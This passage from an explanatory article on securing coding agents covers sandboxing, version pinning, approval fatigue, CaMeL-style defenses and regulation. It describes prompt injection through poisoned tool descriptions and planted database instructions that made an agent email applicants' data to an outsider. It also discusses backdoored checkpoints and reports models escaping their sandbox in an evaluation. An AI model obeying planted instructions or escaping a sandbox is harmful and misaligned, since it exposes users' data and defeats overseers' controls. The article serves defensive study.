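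Agents may also find malicious projects without inventing anything. Island, which makes a secure browser for companies, studied a campaign of about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, some of which posed as skills and MCP servers. In its tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all brought up repositories from the campaign without being given a link. These were the company's own trials, so they show how an attack could happen, not that anyone was attacked this way. An agent that relies on search rankings and star counts will be affected by any manipulation of them, and Apiiro's figures suggest that attackers have manipulated them a lot.

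### What gets counted and what goes unnoticed

Attackers caused most of the confirmed damage in these incidents through stolen accounts, automatic updates and misplaced confidence in familiar names, without needing to exploit a model's trust. These methods predate language models. AI developers were attractive targets because their machines hold valuable credentials, and agent programs gave attackers some new places to put malicious code.

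However, these proportions may be imprecise. ReversingLabs, ESET, Zenity, Apiiro, StepSecurity, Straiker and Island all sell security products, and Pezo's article ends by recommending the company's own MCP server and skills, which users would also have to trust. The firms' findings may well be correct, and the public would know much less without them. But these firms have little reason to choose measures that give small numbers, and the most quoted figures here are total installs, flagged files and disabled repositories. LiteLLM and Cursor had an incentive to understate their own breaches, which is relevant to the dispute between 40 minutes and three hours.

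The record is also biased towards attacks that leave traces. Malware has to contact somebody or change something on the victim's machine, and investigators can find the file afterwards. The malicious LiteLLM releases and the fake extension for Cursor were both discovered within a day.

Successful data poisoning might leave no comparable trace. If the small firm's agent wrote a security flaw into one bug fix in 10,000, the firm's engineers would probably think the model had made a mistake, since models do make such mistakes. If each successful poisoning had a 5% chance of public discovery, the probability that ten would all stay hidden would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A lack of public reports would therefore be weak evidence that no poisoning had happened.

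None of the incidents described here is a confirmed poisoning of a deployed frontier model. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack of the kind they had studied, and Microsoft said the same of the kind it had studied, but neither statement covers other kinds of poisoning. To confirm a case, an investigator would need to find the bad behaviour and trace it to the training documents that caused it, and for most deployed models only the developer has those documents.

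## What can builders do when a component can be neither inspected nor traced?

The small firm can't rule out that its checkpoint learned something harmful from a few hundred documents nobody has found, but it can limit what the checkpoint can do. Security engineers call this least privilege. Each part of a system gets only the access its job requires, on the assumption that any part may be hostile. An engineer can usually list which files a program can open, even if they can't tell whether 8 billion weights hide a backdoor.

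### Fencing in the coding agent

The firm first limits which files its agent can reach. The agent needs one code repository, so the firm runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that programs can't normally get out of, with a copy of that repository and none of the firm's other files. The packages and any code in the skill have to run inside the sandbox too, because restricting only the model's tool calls would not have stopped the fake MCP servers.

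The firm can also keep its cloud keys and database passwords out of the sandbox. The agent has to read bug reports and propose changes, so the firm can give it a short-lived access key that allows only those two actions in one project.

The firm blocks every network address except the few the agent needs, such as the issue-tracker server and an internal store of approved packages, because stealing data requires a way to send it out. But a stranger runs the issue-tracker server, and a poisoned tool description could lead the agent to send source code there. The firm can't block that address without losing the tool. The restrictions on the agent limit the loss to one repository, where otherwise it might have included the customer database.

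Inside the sandbox, the agent can edit files and run tests without asking, because the firm can throw the copy away. The agent needs a person's approval to merge a fix into the main code, publish a release or change the build settings.

The fix itself has to leave the sandbox, and a backdoored model could write a security flaw into it. People can at least read a fix, which they can't usefully do with weights. But in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and about 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents write.

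Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

### Fixing versions, and waiting

The firm can record a hash of the checkpoint, every package, the skill and each tool description, and require someone to approve any change. This would stop a rug pull, but not a remote server that keeps the same description and starts returning false answers, because the hash covers only the description's text.

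Waiting a week before adopting new versions would have avoided the LiteLLM and Cursor attacks, which were both over within a day, but not the xz backdoor.

A delay helps only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. That is reasonably likely for malware, which security companies look for in new releases, but unlikely for a poisoned dataset, which might never be exposed. The firm also needs an exception for urgent security fixes. An attacker can describe a malicious release as one, so somebody should look at those releases more closely.

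### Do people read what they approve?

Several of these measures rely on a person to approve changes or actions, so they can fail if that person gets too many prompts and stops reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

The best measurement of how often people reject dangerous commands from a coding agent comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

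The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose and may have been more careless than usual. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most approval prompts with an automatic check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands, far more than the testers did, but still let through about one in nine.

Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do consider a decision when it is worth thinking about.

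Wu and colleagues' survey is consistent with this. In it, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. It was 70% among developers who knew of security incidents or concerning practices involving agents and 43% among those who didn't, and a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general, but they give little reason to think that warning people about the risk will make them read the prompts.

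Some approval prompts tell users too little to be worth reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command that ran a script but not what the script would do.

The obvious improvement is to ask users for approval less often and about bigger things. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes programs that automatically approve everything inside a sandbox and interrupt the user only when an action would cross its boundary, and others that ask the user to approve a whole plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. It also warns that a long run of approvals may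 reflect fatigue instead of growing trust, so a program shouldn't stop asking because of it.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

A sandbox limits what an agent can do, but a planted instruction can still determine what the agent does within those limits. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is meant to prevent this through the design of the system instead of relying on a model to recognise bad instructions.

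CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. Willison (2025) explains CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a meeting reminder.

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the email. It writes a short program: get the last email, extract Bob's address from it, send the reminder to that address.
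2. An interpreter, an ordinary piece of software, runs the program one step at a time and calls the tools.
3. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. This model can only return a value in the expected form, here an email address.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against the firm's policies. If the address came from an untrusted email and isn't a known contact, it can block the message or ask the user.

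An instruction in the email to delete the user's files has no effect, because the program contains no step that deletes files and the planning model never reads the email. The fourth step is needed because the email could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

### What the protection costs

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks and plants malicious instructions in the data they read. It compared CaMeL with Randori, the paper's own agent, which works on similar principles. The table shows the results with GPT-5.2, counting only the attacked runs that finished.

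| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 231 of 231 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 (75%) | 430 of 432 |

The 48 runs cover only 16 different tasks, so the percentages are rough. But a second model's score also fell, from 70.8% to 37.5%, when Garby and colleagues turned the policies on, so the drop is probably real. Most of the protection came from separating planning from reading. In about two-thirds of the task-attack combinations, the attack needed an action that would never appear in the plan.

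CaMeL rules out tasks in which untrusted text has to determine what happens next, such as reading a bill from a file and paying it. Randori recovers some of these tasks by letting the planning model mark certain data as acceptable before it has seen any. Both attacks that beat Randori exploited this. The user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from cannot prevent such an attack, because the user did tell the agent to do what the file said.

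Fixing bugs is awkward for the same reason. The small firm's agent chooses each file based on what it found in the last one, and nobody can write that plan before reading the bug report. One compromise would be to use a fixed plan for the outer steps (fetch the report, produce a fix, run the tests, propose the change) and let a second agent work freely on the fix in a sandbox with no other access.

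Computer-use agents, which operate a screen by clicking and typing, have an even harder version of this problem. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write branches in advance for everything that might appear on the screen. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models working normally.

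CaMeL seems to reduce task success less as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it without policies on a benchmark where several agents cooperate. Task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

They also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass data to one another. Three agents, each using CaMeL, worked together to summarise job applications. The first fetched text from a database, and the coordinating agent included that text in its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so an instruction planted in the database made it email the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues' version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and never shows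 the data to the receiving agent's planning model. Across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. But GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark's fixed attacks are probably easier to resist than attacks adapted to the defence.

Another successor, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), checks plans before any tool runs. It translates the planning model's program into a form that a standard verification tool can examine, and tests it against rules about the order of events. The firm could require, for example, that the tests always run before the agent proposes a change. If a plan breaks a rule, the verification tool returns an example of the violation, and the planning model tries to repair the plan.

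### What CaMeL still trusts

CaMeL prevents text from tool returns from adding actions to the plan. Several of the threats in earlier sections come from somewhere else.

| Where the problem is | Why CaMeL doesn't stop it | What could limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A poisoned tool description | The planning model reads descriptions as trusted text | Fixed descriptions, approval of changes |
| A false fact in a permitted field | The value has the right form and the plan uses it as intended | A second, independent source |
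| A backdoor in the planning model | That model writes the plan | Strict policies, few credentials, a sandbox |
| Harmful code in a package or local MCP server | The code runs outside the interpreter | A sandbox, waiting before updates |

Tool descriptions matter even more here than in an ordinary agent, because the planning model has to write its program before seeing any tool's output. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to expand the descriptions with exact details of what each tool returns. If a firm took those longer descriptions from a stranger's server, the stranger would control more text in the one place CaMeL doesn't guard.

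False facts can also change which steps an agent takes, as well as fill in wrong values. Foerster and colleagues showed that a misleading image or button can make the quarantined model output something untrue, which sends the agent down the wrong branch of its plan. The interpreter follows that branch because it was already part of the plan.

The policies still limit what a backdoored planning model can do, because they apply to any program it writes. Garby and colleagues proved that this holds for their own system as long as the program doesn't mark untrusted data as acceptable. But a policy that lets the agent propose code changes will also let it propose bad ones.

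### The defences are components too

Each of these protections is probably also made by someone else. The LiteLLM attackers apparently got in through a security scanner. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) points out that an attacker who controls an AI system's safety filter could switch it off for selected users while everything looks normal. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its models got out of their sandbox during an internal evaluation in July 2026 through a package store that the sandbox trusted.

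A defence can also simply have bugs. Garby and colleagues found mistakes in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks where data came from.

Still, it is usually better to have to trust an interpreter or a sandbox than a model. People can read an interpreter's code, test its rules one by one, and sometimes prove that it follows them. Garby and colleagues proved this for their interpreter using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They still have to trust Lean, but many people have examined it for other reasons. It also helps if the defences fail independently. If the model running an agent has a backdoor, an automatic check by the same model might have it too, but a network block would not.

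### What guidance and law ask for

The Coalition for Secure AI asks developers to pin every software dependency to a specific version, check its hash and scan it for known flaws. It also asks them to record where training data came from and what they did to it, sign checkpoints and verify the signatures before further training, and ban file formats that can run code when loaded. Each user or program should have only the access to models that it needs. The coalition accepts that developers can't reasonably track every inherited package by hand, so it recommends tools that do it for them.

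These recommendations are voluntary. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, however, requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pre-trained components. A bug-fixing agent would not normally count as high-risk. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it by up to 16 months, so companies should check which date now applies.

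Developers are well behind the guidance. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common safeguard was requiring approval or warnings before risky actions, which 63% of developers did, but people tend to click through these prompts. While 53% restricted their agents' access, only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

Developers also have far fewer remedies for the components that are hardest to inspect. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) analysed 753 security discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub and counted how often developers raised each kind of problem and solution. Developers mentioned problems with software dependencies 201 times and solutions 192 times. For models, they mentioned problems 164 times and solutions 33 times. For data, they mentioned problems 77 times and solutions 6 times.
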